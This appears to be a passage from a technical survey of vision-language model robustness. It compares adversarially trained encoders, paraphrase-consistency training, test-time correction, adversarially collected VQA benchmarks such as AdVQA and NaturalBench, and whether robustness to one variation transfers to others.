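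When Wang and colleagues applied the same tuning to a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed. Malik and colleagues found the same in 2026. In their tests, the average score on clean captions fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on clean questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, while performance under the strong attack stayed at or near zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the tuning raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered the clean results by 4.0 and 2.5 points, respectively.

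A likely reason for the collapse is that an attack on an ordinary CLIP encoder can move the image's vectors almost anywhere. The language model then trains on vectors that carry little reliable information about the image and learns to rely on them less, which also hurts its answers about clean images. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in these runs, so it could not adapt to the attacks.

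The two groups disagree about whether to freeze a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues update ΔCLIP during this tuning, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. Malik and colleagues found that updating AdvXLCLIP-L lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they recommend training only the language model and the connecting layers. The difference in learning rates may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested it.

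### Random noise as a substitute

Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA processes it, a defence that needs no new training. Under the strong attack, this raised the model's performance from near zero to roughly match that of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. They think the defence works because an attacked image's vectors are unstable. Noise moves them back towards those of the clean image, raising the average cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. With the adversarially tuned AdvXLCLIP-L model, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise hardly changed it.

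The defence also held when the attacker allowed for noise by averaging the loss over many noisy copies of the image. But Malik and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to an attacker who knows the whole defence and adapts to it. They recommend adding noise only where the attacker doesn't know what happens to the image before the model processes it.

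## Reworded questions: paraphrases, consistency losses and text encoders

Errors caused by wording need different fixes in models like CLIP and in answering models like LLaVA, because answering models pass the question directly to the language model without using CLIP's text encoder.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

For matching models, Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tests two things at once. A paraphrase $c'$ of a caption $c$ should leave the caption's score with the image unchanged, and a caption $c^\dagger$ with a different meaning should score lower. If $s(I,c)$ is the cosine between the vectors of image $I$ and caption $c$, the two measures are

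$$E_{\text{inv}} = \text{mean}\,\big|s(I,c)-s(I,c')\big|,\qquad E_{\text{sens}} = \text{mean}\,\big[s(I,c)-s(I,c^\dagger)\big]$$

The first is the invariance error, which should be small, and the second is the sensitivity gap, which should be large. Lee also reports the positive rate, the share of altered captions that score below the original.

A photograph of brown grass shows why the first measure is not enough. The scores in the first three rows come from Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, and the last row is an invented model that gives every text the same vector:

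| Model | "brown grass" | "blue grass" | "chestnut grass" | Change under paraphrase | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.249 | 0.013 | −0.004 |
| Fine-tuned on changes of meaning | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuned on changes of meaning and paraphrases | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.241 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Ignores the text | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |

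The invented model has perfect invariance because it doesn't distinguish between captions. CLIP scores the false caption slightly above the true one. Fine-tuning on changes of meaning corrected that order but put the paraphrase below the false caption. Adding paraphrases to the training examples fixed both errors, at least for this image.

Lee applied the two measures to nine encoders, using 40,000 photographs from COCO with five human captions each. Simple rules produced the paraphrases, often by adding a phrase such as "a photo of". Other rules changed the meaning by swapping one object, colour or number for another. Five of the nine encoders show the range of results:

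| Encoder | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

The invariance error is hard to interpret alone because some models' scores are more spread out than others'. OpenCLIP's error is twice EVA02's, but its gap is also larger. The gap is about five times the error for OpenCLIP, six times for EVA02 and only three times for CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP also recognises some changes much better than others, ranking the true caption first for 95.5% of object swaps but only 66.5% of number swaps.

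SigLIP's result is suspicious. A positive rate near 50% means that it scores "a cat" above "a person" for a photograph of a cat only about half the time, yet SigLIP is good at zero-shot classification, which depends on scoring the correct caption higher. Lee suggests that the cause is SigLIP's loss, which scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking captions against each other. A mistake in preparing the text for SigLIP would produce the same pattern, so the result needs replication. It is also weak evidence about Qwen3-VL, which takes only its image encoder from SigLIP-2.

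### Flip rates in answering models

For models that answer questions, researchers usually report the flip rate, the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. Accuracy can hide these changes, because it stays the same if rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. When *OpenView* (2025) rephrased every question in its benchmark, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 62.9%, but that small drop doesn't show how many answers changed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) measured both accuracy and flip rate in four pathology models, and found that paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

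The largest set of such tests, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), contains 26,850 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases of them. A language model checked that each paraphrase would have the same answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. Across nine VLMs, flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rewording how the question asks about a finding, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed 25% to 35%.

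Flip rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same number of paraphrases per question. A model with an independent 10% chance of changing its answer on each paraphrase will change it at least once on 10% of questions with one paraphrase and on 41% with five.

### Training on more phrasings

The simplest data-centric remedy is to train on more ways of saying the same thing. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) used a language model to rewrite CLIP's training captions. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) generated paraphrases of web captions and fine-tuned only the text encoder on them. A query and its paraphrase then retrieved more similar lists of images, with gains of up to 2.0% and 5.6% on two measures of similarity.

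Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*, trained LLaVA-1.5 on its usual 665,000 examples and changed only the wording around each question. They used between 10 and 15,000 templates to present the question and its options, then tested the models on 25 new templates written by hand. With 5,000 training templates, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the new templates rose from 48.6% to 54.6%, and the average gap between its best and worst template fell from 14.2 points to 6.5.

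The 7-billion-parameter model did best with 5,000 templates and the 13-billion-parameter one with only 100, beyond which accuracy declined. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers using 100 questions from each of the benchmarks on which they report the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. The templates leave the question itself unchanged, so this tests framing more than paraphrase.

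An experiment from October 2026 tests real paraphrases and has the control that most of this work lacks. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied OpenVLA, a robot model that learns each set of ten simulated tasks from just ten fixed instructions. On one set, it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the original instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase, a loss of 38.0 points. They then trained it further with LoRA on the same demonstrations, either with paraphrased instructions or with the original ones:

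| Further training | Effect of a paraphrase on success |
|---|---|
| None | −38.0 points |
| Original instructions | −32.0 points |
| Paraphrased instructions | +2.0 points |

In the control, extra training alone recovered little of the loss, so nearly all the benefit came from the new phrasings. The result held in a second training run, and the benefit also extended to phrasings not used in training. Training took about an hour.

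Li and colleagues also checked that the model had not become stable by ignoring its instructions. They gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. A model that ignored the text would still complete the original task. OpenVLA needed the right instruction for nearly all its success, both before and after training on paraphrases. Two stronger robot models could do many of the tasks without the right instruction, and paraphrases hurt them only on the one set of tasks where they needed it. Their apparent robustness on the other sets is therefore weak evidence of how well they understand language.

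A language model had approved all the paraphrases, but one of the researchers reviewed 240 and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. Restricting the test to the remaining pairs left each measured loss within its original margin of error, so bad paraphrases do not explain the result. Such a high share would still be a problem in training data generated this way, because a paraphrase with a different meaning teaches the model the wrong answer.

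### A consistency loss and its collapse

A training-centric method can instead penalise the model directly for answering two phrasings differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google, in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (March 2026). They added LoRA adapters to layers 15 to 19 of the language model, froze the image encoder and trained on 500 pairs of yes-or-no questions about X-rays.

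Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" given the original question, $p'$ those given the paraphrase, and $y$ the correct answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')+D_{\text{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\big]}_{\text{consistency}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big[-\log p(y)-\log p'(y)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. It gives different values in the two directions, so the loss averages both and treats neither phrasing as the standard.

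When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained with the consistency term alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and accuracy fell to chance. The formula explains why this can happen. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of $a$ for one phrasing and $b$ for the other, the consistency term equals

$$\tfrac12\,(a-b)\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

The correct answer does not appear in it, so any value of $a$ is equally good as long as $b$ matches. Suppose the correct answer is "No":

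| Probability of "Yes" for the two phrasings | Consistency term | Accuracy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 | 1.25 | 2.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 |

The consistency term cannot distinguish the model that is always wrong from the one that is right. A constant answer is also probably easier to learn, because the model only has to stop responding to the question, whereas the useful solution requires it to ignore the wording and still respond to the medical finding. The accuracy term rules out the constant answer by heavily penalizing it whenever the correct answer is "No". ConsistRoll, the reinforcement learning method for rotated images, avoids the same problem by rewarding agreement only between correct answers.

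With both terms, the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 questions to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or by three questions. On 250 X-ray questions from a Spanish hospital, which the training did not include, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

These results don't show how much the consistency term contributed. The accuracy term is ordinary training on both phrasings with the correct answer, which amounts to paraphrase augmentation. Sadanandan and Behzadan report no run with only the accuracy term, so this data-centric part of the method could account for much of the improvement.

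They had chosen layers 15 to 19 because an internal feature at layer 17 seemed to respond to phrasing. Applying LoRA to the first 11 layers instead worked slightly better. It cut the average difference in the model's yes-or-no preference between two phrasings of a question by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19.

### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

The accuracy term rules out one constant answer for everything, but a model can still become consistent by relying on the question and ignoring the X-ray. In a follow-up, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, removed the images and counted how many answers stayed the same. These results are for two medical VLMs on 98 and 78 questions, respectively, with five paraphrases each:

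| Model | Flip rate | Answers unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 55.1% |
| With consistency training, layers 15–19 | 20.4% | 65.3% |
| With consistency training, all layers | 4.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 79.5% |
| With consistency training | 21.8% | 67.9% |

For MedGemma, each reduction in flips came with less dependence on the image. Some answers would stay the same without the image by chance, since there are only two options, but chance does not explain the rise from 55% to 81%. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that training for consistency systematically weakens a model's use of the image. Their results for LLaVA-Rad don't fit that conclusion, because on these questions training reduced both its flips and the share of answers that stayed the same without the image.

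*PSF-Med* contains another exception. Setting the layer-17 feature to zero cut MedGemma's flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, and the share of answers that stayed the same when the image was replaced with a blank one fell from 66.4% to 63.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 points. Consistency and use of the image can therefore improve together, but the flip rate alone does not show whether they did.

### LEAF: training against typing errors

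CLIP's text encoder is much more robust to paraphrases than to misspellings. *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval* (2024) reports that changing a caption's style or translating it into another language and back lowered CLIP's retrieval score by 0.6% to 3.6%, while character errors lowered it by 19% to 35%.

LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), the method that *Robustness in Both Domains* introduced in 2025, addresses these errors by applying FARE's loss to text. It trains the text encoder $f_\theta$ to give an attacked sentence $S'$ the vector that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the clean sentence $S$:

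$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{d(S_i,S'_i)\le k}\ \big\|f_\theta(S'_i)-f_0(S_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. Training uses $k=1$. An attacker can't nudge a letter slightly as one can a pixel, so LEAF searches for a damaging change in two steps:

1. Put a space at each of 50 random positions in turn, and keep the position where this raises the loss most.
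2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the one that raises the loss most.

The search rejects changes that create a new English word, because turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning. Text training without this restriction lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 74.7% to 65.5%.

When classifying news articles by topic, the model's accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. The model had a FARE-trained image encoder, and its clean ImageNet accuracy fell by about two points. In image retrieval with two attacked characters per query, the correct image ranked first for 40.2% of queries, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP. Accuracy on clean queries hardly changed.

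Training with one random typing error per sentence, instead of one found by search, raised accuracy on attacked news articles by 9.9 points, about half the full method's gain of 18.7 points. This version still uses FARE's loss but needs no attack on the current weights, so the data-centric component again accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

LEAF trains the text encoder separately from the image encoder. Combining the two gave a model that resisted attacks on either input, but nobody tested it against an attacker who alters both together. The earlier results for MAT show that such attacks can be much stronger. LEAF also doesn't train against attacks that replace whole words, since these often change the meaning. It can't help LLaVA-like models, which don't use CLIP's text encoder.

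### Correcting the model at test time

Someone who can't retrain a model might ask the same question in several ways and combine the answers. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA by running three paraphrases at every step and choosing the action closest to the others. The success rate was 53.2%, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase and 85.6% for the original instruction.

To explain the small gain, they write the action for paraphrase $k$ as $a^*+b_k+\varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is a correct action, $b_k$ the systematic error caused by that wording and $\varepsilon_k$ random error. The expected squared error of the average over $K$ paraphrases is

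$$\Big\|\frac1K\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2+\frac1{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

Averaging reduces the second term, but it reduces the first only if the errors from different wordings cancel. OpenVLA's errors mostly did not cancel, because it had not been trained on any of the paraphrases.

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, go further and update the model's weights for each question. The model first answers several rephrasings. The method groups near-identical answers and takes the most common answer in the largest group as the target. It then makes one to four updates, using one loss that brings the output distributions for the rephrasings together and another that raises the probability of the target answer. Finally, it keeps the update after which the answers agree most. The results on rephrased questions were:

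| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.2 | 39.6 | 48.6 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 42.9 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 93.6 |

The gains in consistency are partly to be expected, because the method trains on the same rephrasings that the test compares. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, since the method does not use the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy further, to 42.6%, but its consistency only to 63.8%.

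Most of the gain in consistency comes from the target answer. In a small ablation on LLaVA-Next, the agreement loss alone raised consistency from 52.3% to 52.9%, while the target alone raised it to 85.6%. The target also helps prevent the collapse seen in MedGemma, since it ties the updates to an answer the model already gives. Keeping the number of updates small probably helps too. When every question received the same number of updates, two worked best, and more lowered the overall score.

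But when the most common answer is wrong, the method makes the model repeat it. Chou and colleagues also tested photographs redrawn in different artistic styles. Qwen2-VL's consistency across styles rose from 61.7% to 99.1%, but its accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.6%.

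## Questions collected because models fail them

Adversarial data collection means finding new questions that a model gets wrong, rather than rewording existing ones, and keeping them for testing or training. Unlike benchmarks such as VLM-RobustBench, it leaves the images unchanged, so the difficulty comes from what the questions require, such as counting small objects or reading a sign.

### How the collection works

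A typical round goes as follows:

1. An annotator looks at an image and writes a question about it.
2. The target model answers immediately.
3. If the answer is right, the annotator tries another question, up to a set limit. If it is wrong, the question moves on to the checks.
4. Other people check that the model was wrong and that the question is fair, meaning that it needs the image and that the image is enough to answer it.
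5. Around ten people answer the question, and their answers become the reference.

The checks are needed because annotators are rewarded for fooling the model, and an ambiguous question can fool it just as a difficult one can. For example, "What is the person doing?" is ambiguous if the photograph shows several people doing different things.

### The two human-written sets of 2021

Two groups used this procedure in 2021, when models were approaching human accuracy on the standard VQA v2 questions. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues built AdVQA by attacking a single model, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge. In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues attacked three models, choosing one at random for each question. They collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models between rounds.

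| | AdVQA | Adversarial VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 46,807 questions | 243,000 questions, including some the models got right |
| Target models | MoViE+MCAN | LXMERT, UNITER-B, UNITER-L |
| Average attempts by annotators | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Human accuracy | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Accuracy of models not trained on the set | 28 to 37 | 19 to 21 |

The last row leaves out AdVQA's own target, which scored 13.9%. Most of these models scored around 70% on VQA v2.

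The models scored barely higher than methods that ignore the image. On AdVQA, giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 31.9%, and BERT, a language model that received only the question, scored 30.2%. The best model, M4C, could read text in images.

Part of the gap in Adversarial VQA arose because models in 2021 selected answers from a fixed list of a few thousand, and for about 12% of the questions the right answer was not on the list. Li and colleagues calculate that a perfect model restricted to this list would have scored 79.3%. Current VLMs generate free-form answers, so they do not have this limitation.

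### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) replaced the human question writers with models and arranged the questions so that a model cannot score well by ignoring the image. Its construction starts from captioned photographs. CLIP and BLIP-2, another matching model, search for two photographs whose captions they confuse. If $S(i,t)$ is the score for image $i$ with caption $t$, a pair qualifies when a wrong match beats a right one, for example when

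$$S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_0,t_1)$$

Annotators discard pairs where one caption fits both images. ChatGPT then writes two questions from the captions, each with opposite answers for the two images. A question stays only if two people agree on the answers. The English part has 7,600 image-question pairs, in groups of four.

An invented group shows how the scoring works:

| Question | Photo 1: dog on the sofa, cat on the floor | Photo 2: cat on the sofa, dog on the floor |
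|---|---|---|
| Is the dog on the sofa? | Yes | No |
| Is the cat on the sofa? | No | Yes |

Ordinary accuracy counts each of the four answers separately. Question accuracy gives a point only if the model answers a question correctly for both photos, and group accuracy only if all four answers are right. A model that always answers "Yes" gets 50% ordinary accuracy here but zero on the other two measures. A model that makes one mistake gets 75% ordinary accuracy, 50% question accuracy and zero group accuracy. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16, or about 6%.

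| | Ordinary accuracy | Question accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |

Group accuracy makes the gap between models and people look much larger. o3 trails people by 37 points on group accuracy but by only about 11 points on ordinary accuracy. If its errors were independent, an ordinary accuracy of 86.1% would give a group accuracy of $0.861^4$, or 55%, which is almost exactly its score. The same calculation predicts 21% for LLaVA-1.5, well above its actual 12.7%, so its errors tend to affect more groups than independent errors would, probably because it often gives the same answer for both photos.

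Many of the errors come from a bias toward answers such as "Yes". To measure this, *NaturalBench* adjusts the threshold for each group so that the model gives each of the two answers twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy then rises from 40.5% to 75.6%. Part of this rise comes from forcing an even split, which raises the score for guessing from 6% to 17%. But most of it suggests that the model ranked the answers correctly and that its threshold for "Yes" was too low.

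### Newer sets and newer models

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so the remaining gap on NaturalBench is probably smaller now. Newer sets still find large weaknesses in some 2026 models. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests whether common sense misleads a model about what an image shows. These are accuracies on its yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions:

| Model and question type | Image fits common sense | Image contradicts common sense |
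|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, yes-or-no | 93.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.4, multiple choice | 94.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, yes-or-no | 87.7 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple choice | 89.0 | 81.7 |

The ordinary images provide a baseline that AdVQA lacks, so the drop is easier to interpret. The drop also differs greatly between two leading models, so a set built only from GPT-5.4's failures would probably contain many questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answers easily.

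Researchers are also automating more of the work. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies fuzzing, the automated search for inputs that cause failures, to models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) automatically converted an existing benchmark into NaturalBench's format. They also proposed a score that needs no reference answers because it measures whether a model's choice among several options agrees with its yes-or-no answers about each option.

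A model's multiple-choice answers can differ widely from its yes-or-no answers about the same options. On COCO images from NegBench, a test of negation, InternVL3-8B picked the right option 93.2% of the time, but its separate yes-or-no answers identified the right option only 54.1% of the time. A score for how often the two agree could help find difficult questions without human labels, although it would miss errors that a model makes consistently.

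### Training on the failures

Training on questions that models fail raised accuracy on other questions from the same set. Fine-tuning on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions raised two models' accuracy on its test questions by 7.5 and 6.1 points. Training on half of NaturalBench raised group accuracy on the other half by about 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 for GPT-4o. Some of that gain could come from learning to answer "Yes" less often, and *NaturalBench* does not report whether the gain carried over to other tests.

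Li and colleagues provide something close to the four-way comparison of data and training that the first section recommended. UNITER-B is a transformer that processes image regions and words together. VILLA-B is the same model with adversarial training, in which PGD perturbs the image and word vectors. They trained each on the usual questions, with and without the new ones:

| Training | Adversarial VQA | VQA v2 |
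|---|---|---|
| UNITER-B, usual questions | 18.8 | 72.7 |
| UNITER-B, new questions added | 24.1 | 72.7 |
| VILLA-B, usual questions | 19.7 | 73.4 |
| VILLA-B, new questions added | 26.1 | 74.3 |

The new questions added 5.3 points to UNITER-B's accuracy, adversarial training added 0.9, and the two together added 7.3. For the larger versions of these models, the new questions added 4.2 points, while adversarial training alone made no difference. The new questions helped more than adversarial training in both cases, but even the best result is about 50 points below human accuracy.

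The gain also overstates how much the model learned about images. Li and colleagues trained a version of UNITER-B on the same data without images. The version with images scored 5.2 points higher on questions from the first round, but only 0.5 points higher on questions from the third (23.3% against 22.8%). Much of what the model learned from the new questions may therefore be which answers are common in this set, such as counts other than two.

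### MANGO: noise instead of new questions

A year earlier, three of the same researchers had proposed a training-centric alternative. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, introduced MANGO (Multimodal Adversarial Noise Generator), which trains a small network to produce harmful noise. Let $v$ be the vectors of the image regions, $w$ those of the question's words, $y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ random Gaussian noise. The generator $g_\phi$ turns $\alpha$ into a perturbation of fixed length, and the two networks compete over

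$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(v,w),y\big)+\beta\Big(\ell\big(f_\theta(v+g_\phi(\alpha),w),y\big)+D\big(f_\theta(v+g_\phi(\alpha),w),f_\theta(v,w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean input, the second is the loss on the perturbed input, and the third, $D$, is the same kind of consistency loss as in the MedGemma experiment. A second generator produces noise for the words. Because the generators learn which noise is harmful, MANGO does not need a separate PGD search for every example. This made its training steps 25% faster than VILLA's.

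MANGO also hides random image regions and inserts blank tokens into the questions, which is ordinary data augmentation.

Both papers fine-tuned UNITER-B and tested it on the same six robustness tests, with nearly identical starting scores. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Test | New questions from Adversarial VQA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions, accuracy | +0.9 | +1.2 |
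| Logical combinations of questions, accuracy | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Logical combinations with added statements, accuracy | +1.4 | +6.5 |
| Reasoning question and its sub-questions all correct | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Inconsistent answers after an image edit, all question types | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Inconsistent answers after an image edit, counting questions | −1.6 | −2.6 |

MANGO did better on all six, without any new questions. Its largest gain was on a yes-or-no test where UNITER-B had scored 50%, no better than guessing. The adversarial noise accounts for about half of that gain. In the ablation that perturbed only the words, noise alone raised accuracy from 50.0% to 53.0%, and adding blank tokens raised it further to 56.5%. Questions in this test average 15 words, compared with 6 in the training data, and Li, Gan and Liu think the extra tokens help because they make the training questions longer.

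All six tests derive from the VQA datasets on which the models trained, so they favour methods that help with variations on familiar questions. Adversarial VQA contains different images and many more questions about counting, reading and relations between objects. MANGO has no published result on it, but VILLA, the most similar method, gained only 0.9 points there. A plausible explanation from Li and colleagues is that adding noise to the vectors hardly changes the mix of question types and objects in the training data. The noise can stabilise answers that the model almost gets right but cannot provide examples of skills missing from the data.

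### Do the questions measure only the target's faults?

As with ImageNet-A, the target model is bound to score badly, and other models might find the questions easy. AdVQA allows a direct test of this objection, because Sheng and colleagues trained a second copy of the target's architecture from a different random start:

| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 73.6 | 13.9 |
| Same architecture, trained again | 69.8 | 30.0 |

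The target lost 60 points and the second copy lost 40, so about a third of the target's drop was specific to the model that the annotators attacked. The comparison slightly favors the second copy, because Sheng and colleagues chose its best checkpoint using AdVQA questions, which they could not do for the target.

The other two thirds of the selected questions also fooled the second copy. The target had answered roughly 60% of all the annotators' questions correctly, so if the two copies' errors had been unrelated, the second copy should have answered about 60% of the selected questions correctly. Instead, it scored near 30%, as did models with quite different architectures.

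The questions in the other sets are also hard for models they were not collected against. On Adversarial VQA, BUTD and ClipBERT scored 19.7% and 21.2%, about the same as the three models the annotators had targeted. The earlier *Inverse Visual Question Answering* (2018) collected 282 questions from the mistakes of four models, and a fifth model also did poorly on them. Models released at about the same time are often trained on similar data, which may explain why they share so many faults.

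Selecting questions that models fail can still distort a ranking. NaturalBench compared randomly paired photographs with pairs chosen because CLIP and BLIP-2 confused them. InternLM-XC2-7B beat GPT-4o by 84.5% to 72.5% in group accuracy on the random pairs, but GPT-4o won by 38.3% to 29.0% on the confusing ones. A score on such a set therefore measures how well a model handles a particular kind of difficulty and is a poor guide to which model is better overall.

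### Repeated rounds

The questions also become easier for newer models, as the rise in NaturalBench scores from LLaVA-1.5 to o3 shows. The usual response is to keep collecting new ones. Sheng and colleagues suggest putting each new leading model into the loop, and Li and colleagues tried a version of this by retraining their target models on the earlier rounds before starting the next. Annotators found the retrained models no harder to fool, needing an average of 1.6 attempts in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The annotators also adapted by asking more counting questions each round, which made up 23% of a sample from the first round and 35% of one from the third.

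Repeated rounds therefore keep the test difficult, but training on earlier rounds did little to make the models robust to the next. After training on the first round, UNITER-B improved by 5.0 points on that round's test questions but fell by 1.2 points on the second round's. The fall is misleading because annotators had chosen the second round's questions to fool models trained this way. BUTD, ClipBERT and the two sizes of VILLA give a fairer estimate because annotators had not chosen questions to fool them. Training these models on the earlier rounds raised their accuracy on the next one by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

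## Whether robustness to one variation carries over to others

Training on one round of difficult questions did little to improve performance on the next round, even though people had written both in the same way. Blur, a new viewpoint and a pixel attack differ from one another far more than those rounds did, so there is less reason to expect robustness to one to carry over to the others.

### What each route can cover in principle

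Added data lowers the loss at particular inputs. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. If $x$ is a training example, a new input $x'$ at distance $r$ with the same correct answer then satisfies

$$\ell(x') \le \ell(x) + Lr$$

Tiny adversarial perturbations can raise the loss sharply, so $L$ must be large for ordinary models, and the bound is useful only very close to the training examples.

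A min-max loss instead names a set $S$ of changes, such as all perturbations up to $\varepsilon$. If training brings the worst-case loss on an image $x$ down to $\kappa$, then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S$$

The guarantee covers perturbations in $S$ that never came up in training, so within $S$ it is stronger than any that added data can give. But it holds only for the training images, and only if the attack used in training finds the worst case. It does not apply outside $S$.

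Most natural variations exceed the limit on pixel changes. Dimming an image by 10%, for example, changes a colour value of 200 by 20 steps, five times the limit at $\varepsilon = 4/255$. The enlargement that did the most damage in the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues is not a small pixel change either.

Some other pixel attacks also exceed the per-value limit used in training. Changing each of the 150,528 colour values in an image by 2/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean ($L_2$) length of about 3. An attacker limited only by that length could instead change nine values from zero to the maximum. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255 remain vulnerable to $L_2$ perturbations and to adversarial patches, which can change a small area by any amount.

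Models can generalise further than these bounds guarantee. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on other styles improved accuracy on sketches by about 11 points. Researchers therefore have to measure whether robustness carries over for each pair of variations.

### Adversarially trained encoders and unusual viewpoints

The clearest such measurement comes from Ruan and colleagues, who gave LLaVA four versions of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14: the original, TeCoA and FARE (both trained at 4/255), and their own viewpoint-tuned encoder. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA named the object exactly:

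| Image encoder | Photographs, ordinary poses | IM3D renderings | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.1 | 46.7 | 20.4 |
| TeCoA | 41.9 | 26.3 | 8.7 |
| FARE | 42.1 | 35.2 | 12.7 |
| Viewpoint-tuned CLIP | 43.5 | 49.4 | 26.4 |

Adversarial training made the model worse at unusual viewpoints. TeCoA lost more than half of the original encoder's accuracy on ImageNet-V+ and FARE lost more than a third, although both lost only about 2 points on ordinary photographs. The ranking was the same with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, with 26.4% for the viewpoint-tuned encoder, 21.2% for CLIP, 12.1% for FARE and 8.4% for TeCoA.

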